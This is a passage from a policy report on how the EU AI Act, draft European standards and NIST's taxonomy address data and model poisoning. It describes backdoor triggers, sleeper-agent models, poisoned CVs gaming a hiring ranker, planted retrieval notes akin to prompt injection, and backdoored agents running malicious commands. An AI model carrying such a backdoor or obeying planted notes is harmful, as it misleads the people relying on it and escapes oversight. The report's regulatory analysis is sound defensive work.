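The Act's use of "third party" supports the broader reading. Article 25(4), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, applies the term to a company that supplies an AI model to the provider of a high-risk system. Permission to supply a model does not include permission to change the buyer's results whenever a secret phrase appears. Article 15(5) also describes model poisoning as tampering with a pre-trained component, without requiring the attacker to come from outside the company that made it.

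Someone also has to use a backdoor after it is planted. Suppose an applicant learns the trigger from a contact at the supplier and puts it in a CV to reach the top of the ranking. The applicant is an unauthorised third party exploiting a vulnerability in the system, whoever created it. This is the best argument for the broader reading, because it holds even if the supplier counts as authorised.

This reading fails when nobody sends the trigger on purpose. An innocent user could easily mention the year 2024, which was the trigger in the sleeper-agent models. The only attempt to alter the system's behaviour would then be the planting of the backdoor, so it would again matter whether the supplier counts as an unauthorised third party. The requirement is even harder to apply to a provider that plants a backdoor in its own system, since a provider cannot be a third party to itself.

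Other parts of Article 15 could fill some of these gaps. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Article 15(4) requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A model that behaves differently when its input contains a particular phrase is inconsistent in the ordinary sense of the word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research on robustness covers hostile and accidental causes of changed outputs. The Act separates robustness from cybersecurity, so a lawyer may have to decide whether a supplier's backdoor is an attack or a fault.

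The broader reading seems better because it fits the wording of Article 25(4). The narrower reading would also give a strange result, since a supplier is in the best position to plant a backdoor. Article 15 does not apply yet, so neither reading has been tested in a real case. Even on the broader reading, Article 15 places the duty on the software company that installed the model. The supplier that planted the backdoor is liable under that article only if it is itself the provider of the high-risk system.

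### The evidence a provider must produce

Article 11 tells the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out its minimum contents. Several items bear on poisoning:

- datasheets on the training data, including where it came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was cleaned, with outlier detection given as an example
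- any use of pre-trained systems from third parties, and how the provider modified them
- testing procedures and metrics, with logs and with reports dated and signed by the people responsible
- "cybersecurity measures put in place", which is the full text of that item

Annex IV contains provenance demands, test demands and a very short process demand. An auditor could learn a good deal from the required documentation about how carefully the provider worked. But the annex does not require providers to test for backdoors or to state which kinds their tests could have found. It gives outlier detection as an example of data cleaning, but this is the method that the ordinary-looking technical notes used by Hu and colleagues would be most likely to evade.

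Article 10 requires data governance to cover "data collection processes and the origin of data" (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). It also says data sets must be free of errors to the best extent possible. An insulting review labelled as positive is clearly an error, and screening for accidental labelling mistakes might catch it. Poisoned examples whose text and label both look normal are harder to describe as errors until someone discovers their purpose.

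It is less clear how far Article 10 applies when the provider buys its model. The article requires developers to build systems on data that meets its criteria, without distinguishing between data the provider collected and data its supplier used years before. If the article covers both, the provider is responsible for billions of words it has never seen. If it covers only the provider's own fine-tuning data, the high-risk rules make no one responsible for the rest. The provider needs information from its supplier in either case.

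### What the supplier owes the provider

Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply.

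The older wording, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* page, mentioned systems, tools, services, components and processes. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had already read "components" as including models, so the amendment did more to settle whether models were covered than to create a new duty. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials also wanted breaches to be punishable, and the final text provides for fines.

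Such an agreement could do more against backdoors than any other instrument in the Act, because it could give a provider the right to inspect training records, scan the weights or send in an auditor. But Article 25(4) states what the agreement must achieve and leaves the contents to the parties. Under Recital 88, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, and training data is often one of their most closely guarded secrets. A supplier with a strong bargaining position might offer only a signed statement that it filtered its data, and a small software company might have to accept that. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms, which would help smaller buyers if they covered data and weights.

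Article 25(4) does not require an agreement from suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The exemption covers a small sentiment classifier, for example, but not a large language model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page encourages exempt developers to publish model cards and data sheets anyway.

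This leaves out some models that are easy to poison. A provider that downloads a narrow model from a public hub still has the full duty under Article 15 but has no right to help from the model's maker. Providers that use general-purpose models have that right in law, but a company that downloads weights from a hub may never have dealt with the developer. It is hard to see how the two would negotiate the agreement the Act expects.

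A different rule, the amended Article 25(2), applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then hand over adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty to disclose known failures also works poorly for backdoors, because a supplier doesn't know about a backdoor that an outsider secretly planted and won't disclose one it planted itself.

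### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control for every use in Annex III except biometrics. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, reads its own technical documentation and decides whether the system complies. VDE, a German technical association, confirms that this procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The seller of the applicant-ranking program would therefore carry out its own assessment.

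Providers of biometric systems can also use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. For products covered by Annex I, the relevant product law sets the procedure. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer may avoid outside assessment only if that product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

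A notified body has much better access than a customer. Annex VII lets it see the training data and carry out its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters, which it could use to run a scanner like Microsoft's. The Act prescribes no particular test, so whether it would do so depends on its expertise and the standard it works from.

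National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale, can also demand documents and training data from the provider. They may obtain source code if other checks are not enough. But a provider cannot hand over data it never received. If an investigation stalls because a general-purpose model's developer holds the information, Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a narrow model from a small supplier.

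Under this report's definition, a regulator can verify some of the duties. It could discover that the provider never screened its data, has no record of where its model came from, or signed a report on tests that nobody ran. But it could not confirm that a system meets the resilience requirement. An employer that buys the ranking program has no right under these articles to see the file, so it depends on the instructions for use and whatever it can negotiate.

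Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and a 2026 amendment extended this concession to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) by "providers and operators" punishable. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, so it is doubtful whether the fine applies to the supplier of a narrow model.

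Giving an authority false information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This rule may be easier to enforce than the resilience requirement, because proving that a test report is false requires only the records of the test, while proving that a provider failed to make a system resilient requires an argument about what was appropriate.

### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

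Many high-risk systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products. A provider can use compliance with that law to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15. In 2026, the EU copied this rule from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act into Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

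The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally declares that its product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of this last condition, ordinary software security cannot substitute for protection against poisoning. If a company encrypted its traffic and fixed its bugs promptly but never examined its training data, its declaration would not cover all of Article 15.

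The European Commission's *Recital 77* page says that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. It doesn't mention model poisoning or backdoors, and a recital cannot create a duty. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include placing products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which doesn't cover undiscovered backdoors. The manufacturer also issues the declaration, so this route replaces one self-assessment with another unless the product is of a type that needs outside assessment.

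### New dates and the reason for the delay

None of the high-risk requirements described so far applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for products under Annex I. An amending regulation, which the European Union signed on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The delay covers Articles 10, 11, 15 and 25, so suppliers do not have to sign the new agreements before the new dates.

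According to its recitals, the regulation postponed the date because the technical standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late, and keeping the original date risked a significant rise in compliance costs. The missing standards matter a great deal for poisoning, because providers cannot tell from Article 15(5) alone which tests or records are enough.

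Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect can stay there without complying until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. A ranking program launched in November 2027 with a poisoned model could therefore remain on sale without ever meeting Article 15, provided its design did not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

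The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists what the shorter version must contain. Both versions must describe the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer curated it. This requirement is general, and a description such as "filtered web text from public sources" would not help anyone find 250 poisoned documents in the dataset.

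Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from producing either document, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25(4) still entitles a company that puts an exempt general-purpose model in a high-risk system to a written agreement with the model's developer, even though the company has no right to the standard documentation on which such an agreement would naturally build.

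Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention poisoning or training data.

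Its cybersecurity duty mostly concerns keeping models from leaking. Recital 115 lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, theft and attempts to get around safety measures. It also suggests securing data sets along with weights, algorithms and servers, which could include protecting data from tampering. Adversarial testing could also find a backdoor if the testers looked for one. The documentation rules in Annex XI, as DATUREX reproduces them, require a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including how the developer identified the model's limitations. A developer could satisfy these rules with tests for dangerous capabilities, without searching for a backdoor trigger.

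The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and developers sign it voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to protecting their models well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. Most of the measures cover who may read the model weights, where the company stores them and how it secures the interfaces to them.

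The chapter's list of measures against insiders does, however, include checking training data for signs of tampering. It also includes background checks on staff who can read or change unreleased weights, which could deter an employee from planting a backdoor. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The chapter does not specify how thorough the data check should be or what result would count as a failure, so in this report's terms the check is a process requirement with almost no detail.

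The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and it ends for any model once the developer publishes the weights. These limits make sense for theft, since nobody needs to steal what is freely available, but less sense for poisoning, because a company that installs a less capable or openly published model is just as exposed to a backdoor.

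Developers who sign the code do not get the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would give them. According to the 2026 regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect, though developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Signatories report their security measures to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so a customer cannot check whether anyone examined the training data.

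The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, through an interface or the source code, so that it or experts it appoints can evaluate the model. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

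The 2026 regulation also gave the AI Office power over many systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It excluded several categories, including products under Annex I and systems for critical infrastructure. For the rest, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, order access to the system and bring in outside auditors. These are the Act's strongest access rights for investigating a suspected backdoor, because one company holds the training records, the weights and the finished system. The AI Office cannot use them to enforce Article 15 until December 2027.

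## The European technical standards: prEN 18282 and ETSI EN 304 223

Article 15(5) does not specify which tests a provider must run, what it must record or what result is good enough. The EU leaves such details to technical standards, and it recognises three organisations that write them: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC have jointly drafted a standard specifically for Article 15(5), numbered prEN 18282 ("EN" means a European standard and "pr" means it is still a draft). ETSI published a broader standard on AI security, EN 304 223, in December 2025.

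### The structure of prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. Anyone can buy the full text, and the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), costs from €149.80. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. For the clauses that set requirements, it gives only titles and page numbers.

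The table of contents follows the steps a provider would take, which are to describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, determine the risks, select measures, test them and document the result. The clause on measures treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately, and each has a subclause for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A good data filter alone would leave most of these ten subclauses largely unaddressed.

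The testing clause includes "Poisoning resistance testing" (11.4) and "Acceptance criteria" (11.9), whose titles match what a provider most needs to know, which is what counts as a test and as a pass. Each part fits on one page with several other headings, which leaves room for a principle or a threshold but not for a detailed procedure for each type of model. The part on adversarial testing is longer, with four subclauses, including one on what the attacker knows.

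The definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft clarify some points that the Act leaves vague. "Control for" was the least clear of the Act's five verbs, and the draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. Having a person review every rejected job application would count. Detection can rely on monitoring, on the characteristics of the data or on "deviations from expected operation". A backdoor causes no such deviation until somebody uses the trigger, so monitoring would normally reveal it only after the first attack.

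The draft also defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act, as manipulation of a model's parameters, architecture or training process, and a note names backdoors as one of the results. This definition covers an employee's edits to the training code as well as a backdoored model that a provider installs unchanged, which the Act misses on a literal reading.

The draft does less about a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own model. The definition does not restrict who the attacker may be, but the introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties" and the definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties". The argument over whether a supplier can be a third party therefore also applies to the draft. The draft's scope also repeats the Act's narrower wording on pre-trained components, and a standard cannot change the law in any case.

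The draft prEN 18282 leaves out some defences against poisoning, because it excludes conventional IT security and does not replace the Act's data-governance requirements. For example, an intruder who steals a password and edits the training data has poisoned it, but other standards cover password security. A provider could therefore follow prEN 18282 in full and still keep its training data on a badly protected server.

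According to its catalogue entry, prEN 18282 was due to go out for comment by 27 August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC sent it out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The comment period in Germany closed on 15 July, and the catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The text may change because the committee has to deal with the comments before publication.

Providers will gain a presumption of compliance only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, not when it is published. The presumption will cover only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex to the draft sets out. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the forecast date, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before Article 15 takes effect.

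### What a poisoning test could measure

"Poisoning resistance" could refer to how well a provider's defences work against new poison. To measure this, a tester plants poisoned examples in the training data, lets the provider filter the data and train as usual, and checks whether the resulting model misbehaves. For the film-review classifier, the tester could add 50 poisoned sentences and require that the model misjudge fewer than, say, 5% of negative sentences about the film. The classifier would fail because it misjudged 49%. Two testers who planted the same sentences should get similar figures, so the test is reasonably objective.

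The same phrase could refer to whether the finished model already contains a backdoor. To check this, the tester would need a detector such as Microsoft's scanner, which has its limits.

Planting poison gives a clearer result, but it tests the provider's process, not the product on sale. A provider could pass easily and still sell a model in which a supplier's employee had planted a backdoor a year earlier. The result also depends heavily on which attack the tester chooses. A provider whose filter searched for the film's title would pass if the tester planted the crude sentences, but would probably fail with the near-gibberish ones.

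Cost is another obstacle, because each trial requires retraining the model. A company can afford this for a small classifier or for its own fine-tuning, but it cannot repeat the pre-training of a large language model it bought. It could therefore test resistance only at the last stage of training, and a backdoor from an earlier stage would not affect the score.

Two providers' results would be comparable only if an acceptance criterion specified the attack, the amount of poison, the training stage at which the tester adds it, and the highest tolerable rate of misbehaviour. Otherwise, each provider could choose a test it expected to pass.

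### "Objective criteria" and permitted exceptions

The scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Two of the introduction's principles for interpreting and applying the standard weaken this commitment. Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided it can justify them in its technical documentation. Principle 4 states that no one can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

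Principle 4 is hard to object to, since no existing test can rule out every backdoor. But it means that the discovery of a backdoor would not by itself show that the provider had failed to follow the standard. An investigator would have to find a fault in the provider's measures.

Principle 3 is more debatable. In its favour, detection methods are changing quickly, and the published results cover language models of up to 14 billion parameters. A standard that prescribed one scanner would require providers of larger models to use a method that nobody had shown to work at that size. Attackers could also buy the standard and design a backdoor that the test would miss.

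ETSI has taken a flexible approach before, in its security standard for internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes that standard as focused on outcomes, letting manufacturers choose the most suitable security solutions for their products.

The main argument against Principle 3 is that providers already have enough flexibility. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider that cannot use a technique may depart from the standard, give up the presumption of compliance and show another way that it meets the Act. Principle 3 appears to let the provider keep the presumption without using the technique. It is unclear how binding the principle is, because it appears in the introduction, where standards bodies do not normally put requirements.

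The only check is a justification that the provider writes, and for most systems in Annex III, no outside body reads it before the system goes on sale. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question more generally whether several of the Act's assessment procedures suit AI systems. A regulator that investigated later would have to argue about what had been reasonably attainable, which is much harder than showing that the system failed a test.

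The exception could also reward providers for buying from secretive suppliers. A company that pays for access to a language model through an interface, and never receives the weights, could record that inspecting them was unattainable. It could then send the model a few thousand ordinary prompts instead, which would probably miss a backdoor. A competitor that had insisted on receiving the weights might have to scan them.

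Standards bodies have been stricter in other fields. In a talk on security rules for radio equipment, ETSI (2021) distinguished objective tests from tests that involve human judgement. Its cybersecurity committee took the view that only objective tests, with an unambiguous pass or fail, would give manufacturers legal certainty. A poisoning test with a fixed attack and a fixed threshold would meet that condition, unlike a provider's explanation of why it took a different approach.

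Letting providers choose their tests seems right as long as no technique works in general, but the standard could still require all of them to list the kinds of backdoor that their tests could not have found and the access that their supplier refused. An auditor could check this list against the test records, and a buyer could compare lists from different providers.

### Poisoned data at inference and retrieval

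CEN-CENELEC's draft defines data poisoning to include the usual case, in which an attacker manipulates the data used to train a model. It also covers the poisoning of data used during inference, when the trained model handles a request, or in retrieval. A program with retrieval looks up documents relevant to the request and gives them to the model along with it. The applicant-ranking program, for example, might look up a company's notes on which past recruits did well. An attacker who added a false note could change the rankings without altering the model or its training data.

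CEN and CENELEC adapted this definition from ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, ISO/IEC 27090 was still a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a text. The European definition could still change if the final ISO text differs. The European draft lists its changes to the ISO wording, and the extension to inference and retrieval is not among them, so it probably comes from ISO.

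The extension goes further than the AI Act, which uses "data poisoning" for attempts to manipulate the training data set. It also overlaps with prompt injection, since a note telling the model to rank a certain applicant first would fit both definitions. A note with false figures about past recruits would be only data poisoning, because it contains no instruction.

Tests of retrieval examine the whole system, because the model in such an attack can be clean, and a scan of its weights would then find nothing. Training data stays the same once a version of the model is finished, but the employer's notes may change every day, so a test before sale cannot detect a note that someone adds a month later. The employer, not the provider, usually decides who can write those notes. Restricting access and monitoring changes are therefore likely to protect retrieval better than a single test.

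In other respects, retrieval is much easier to test than training. A tester can add a false note, run the same applications with and without it, and compare the rankings within minutes. Repairs are easier too, because deleting the note removes the problem, whereas deleting a poisoned document from the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it.

This difference in cost could make the results misleading. If both kinds of test count as poisoning tests, a provider has an obvious reason to prefer the cheaper one. A system could resist every false note and still contain a backdoor, and a customer who reads that it passed "poisoning resistance testing" cannot tell which data the tester poisoned.

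The two attacks can also work together. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, some poisoned agents ran a malicious command after reading text that contained a string of rare characters, which triggered a backdoor in their weights. Retrieval tests with false notes would reveal such a backdoor only if a note happened to contain the trigger, so a tester would also have to search for triggers.

### The British origin of EN 304 223

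ETSI's standard began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code built on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published in 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan to write a voluntary code and use it as the basis for a global standard. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow it.

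According to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* page, the UK government planned to submit the code to ETSI with a guide on how to apply it. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 items that an organisation can track (ETSI, 2025). In December it became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its provisions on training data, model files and testing match the British code almost word for word.

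When EN 304 223 became a European standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, but its new status did not oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard gives a company no basis for claiming a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

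EN 304 223 covers more organisations than prEN 18282, whose requirements apply to the provider of a finished AI system. ETSI assigns duties to developers (who create or adapt a model or system), system operators (who put it to use) and data custodians (who control the data). EN 304 223 therefore applies to a company that makes a language model but never sells a complete product. It probably doesn't apply to a public hub that only hosts other people's models. The UK government expects organisations that sell models without developing or deploying them to be outside the scope of its code, and none of ETSI's roles obviously covers them either.

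ETSI also defines data poisoning more narrowly, limiting it to malicious data in training datasets. A false note in the ranking program's retrieval store would be data poisoning under prEN 18282 but not under EN 304 223. The meaning of a supplier's statement that it has tested for data poisoning therefore depends on which standard the supplier followed.

### Requirements and recommendations in EN 304 223

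Like the British code, EN 304 223 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The difference matters especially for poisoning, because several of the most useful steps against it are only recommendations.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record at least the source, such as the page address, and the date and time |
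| Model files | Release hashes of components supplied to others | – |
| Third-party models | Assess the risks, re-run evaluations and justify the use of a poorly documented or secured model | Make sure that outside providers follow the standard |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers and share the findings |
| Developer's documentation | Keep an audit trail | Give it to operators and data custodians |
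| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies, including those from poisoning |

ETSI's provenance provision requires developers to document where their public data came from, because ETSI expects them to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". If a security researcher reported that an attacker had bought a web domain in March and served poisoned pages from it for six weeks, a developer that had recorded every page address and download time could quickly find out whether those pages were in its dataset. A record that said only "public web pages, spring 2026" might well meet the requirement, but it would not be detailed enough for this check.

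ETSI recommends, but does not require, detailed records to support this kind of search, and only for data from public sources. For fine-tuning data and human feedback, it separately recommends listing the sources. This leaves a weak point, because attackers can do damage by poisoning a very small share of the human judgements used in training.

One provision does require developers, operators and data custodians to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", depending on their access to them. An operator with no access to the training data therefore does not have to check it. ETSI defines sanitisation as removing errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, but does not specify how thorough the checks must be. The same provision refers to the clause on infrastructure for the rules on open source, but that clause contains none.

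An operator that wants to use a third-party model must assess the model's risks. If the model is not "well-documented or secured", the operator must be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance on the grounds that no one else supplies such a model, and must put mitigating controls in place. The operator must also share this documentation with end users, who include employees and consumers. This is an advantage over the AI Act, under which the provider's technical file normally goes only to authorities and assessors. The weakness is that the operator decides whether a model's documentation is good enough, and if it decides that it is, it does not have to justify the choice.

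Developers and operators also "shall re-run evaluations on released models" that they intend to use. This would expose a supplier that had exaggerated its scores or a file that someone had replaced with a worse model, but even repeated evaluations would not reveal a well-made backdoor.

The provision on hashes, or file fingerprints, is the easiest to verify. Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so a recipient can immediately check whether a hash exists and matches the file. The hash is most useful if the developer publishes it in a different place from the model, because an attacker who took over the developer's account on a model hub could otherwise replace both. A digital signature would give better protection, because the attacker would also need the developer's secret key, but the standard does not require one.

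ETSI requires developers to ensure that every model they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". None of its testing provisions mentions backdoors or data poisoning. The standard recommends that organisations consider data poisoning in threat modelling, where they work out how someone might attack their systems, but no provision requires a test for it. A developer could therefore test its model for leaks of personal data, never look for a backdoor and still meet the testing requirement. The standard also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this helps to address threats. TrojAI's activation probes could do this, but only after someone had discovered the trigger.

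One very strict provision of ETSI EN 304 223 says developers and operators must ensure that systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", which by ETSI's definitions include data poisoning. Read literally, it requires an outcome, without the words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" that soften Article 15(5). ETSI probably did not intend a requirement this strict, because it accepts in another provision that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. A customer who found a working backdoor trigger could still cite the strict provision against a supplier that had promised by contract to follow the standard.

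### Assessing conformance with EN 304 223

ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the companion was still in development. The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, did not include it among its four documents in July 2026, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since.

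ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a general framework for repeated audits. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026), the framework is meant to support compliance with the AI Act, particularly for systems that change over time. Repeated audits would suit a retrieval store that changes every day. But the framework is separate from the promised companion to EN 304 223, so suppliers still have no agreed method for showing that they meet that standard's provisions.

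There is also an implementation guide, which ETSI says includes worked cases such as a hospital's chatbot and a law firm that uses an openly available language model. The guide can help a company decide what to do, but the standard lists it as useful reading, not as a condition of conformance. A further report will apply the principles to generative AI in more prescriptive terms. ETSI announced that it will cover deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but did not list poisoning.

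The Future of Privacy Forum reports that ETSI supplemented the standard for consumer devices with a companion document that sets out a method for assessing conformance. According to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, this method makes test results comparable. One weakness the standard addresses is easily guessed passwords. A tester can check in minutes whether a camera accepts "admin" as a password, and a second tester will get the same result.

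Parts of EN 304 223 would allow similar tests. An assessor could pick 100 documents at random from a training set and ask for the address and download time of each. The assessor could also look for the operator's written justification for using a poorly documented model, or confirm that the developer had released a hash for every component it supplied. The provision on withstanding poisoning has no comparable test, so TS 104 216 would have to limit it to named attacks or leave it to the assessor's judgement.

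For now, a supplier's claim to conform to EN 304 223 is based on its own reading of the text. A buyer can secure more by contract, for example in the written agreement that the AI Act will require between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier. A contract that only cited the standard would oblige the supplier to keep an audit trail but not to show it to the buyer. The contract would need to make three of the standard's recommendations binding: recording the address and time of each page, handing over the documentation and sharing the test findings.

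## NIST's taxonomy and the controls built on it

The main US document on poisoning is the taxonomy of attacks that NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues name and describe attacks, define terms and review defences. Unlike the European standards, the taxonomy sets no requirements. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and they deliberately leave open how it should decide whether to use a model when the defences are this weak.

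Other documents build on the taxonomy. It gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so writers of standards and contracts can refer to a specific attack. NIST is now writing security controls that cite these identifiers.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It is still a taxonomy, but adds an index of attacks on AI agents. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to do so.

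### Four classes of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, until nobody can use it. An attacker might do this by mislabeling a large share of the training examples. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers to a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning changes the model's answer to any input that contains the trigger.

Model poisoning, the fourth class, covers direct changes to a trained model in two very different settings. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful update. In the supply chain, the model is already poisoned when it arrives from the supplier.

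The classes of backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning overlap. The attack on the film-review classifier looks like backdoor poisoning, because the film's title works as a trigger. But in their chapter on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues use the term "targeted poisoning" for an attack that changes how a model responds to queries containing a particular word or phrase. If a control cites only one of the two identifiers, whether it covers the film-review attack depends on who classifies the attack.

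They also distinguish "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. For example, an employer's ranking program might keep learning from which applicants did well at interview. A recruitment agency could put the same odd phrase in the CVs of its strongest candidates. The employer would correctly label those CVs as good, so a check for labelling errors would find nothing, but the program might learn to favour the phrase. The agency could then add it to the CVs of weak candidates. Clean-label backdoors usually take more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, but Vassilev and colleagues consider them the more realistic threat.

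### What each class of defence can do

Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice, because the model's accuracy drops. One early method for preventing it tests each training example and discards it if adding it lowers accuracy. This method would do little against a well-made backdoor, whose examples barely affect accuracy.

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and they cite a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs cannot be prevented. The remaining defenses are mostly ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can change the data and recording where it came from. Developers can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model but may make the model less accurate.

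Many more defences exist against backdoors, but developers built most of them for fixed trigger patterns in image classifiers. Data cleaning works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, so a careful attacker poisons less of it. Methods that reconstruct triggers work poorly when the trigger depends on meaning. One model inspection method requires the tester to train thousands of reference models first. This assessment dates from early 2025, before Microsoft published its scanner for language models.

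A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In one design, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose 80 of 101 models classify a review as negative and 21 as positive. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. An attacker who plants 29 examples can change at most 29 votes, which would still leave a majority of 51 to 50 for negative, but a thirtieth example could reverse the result.

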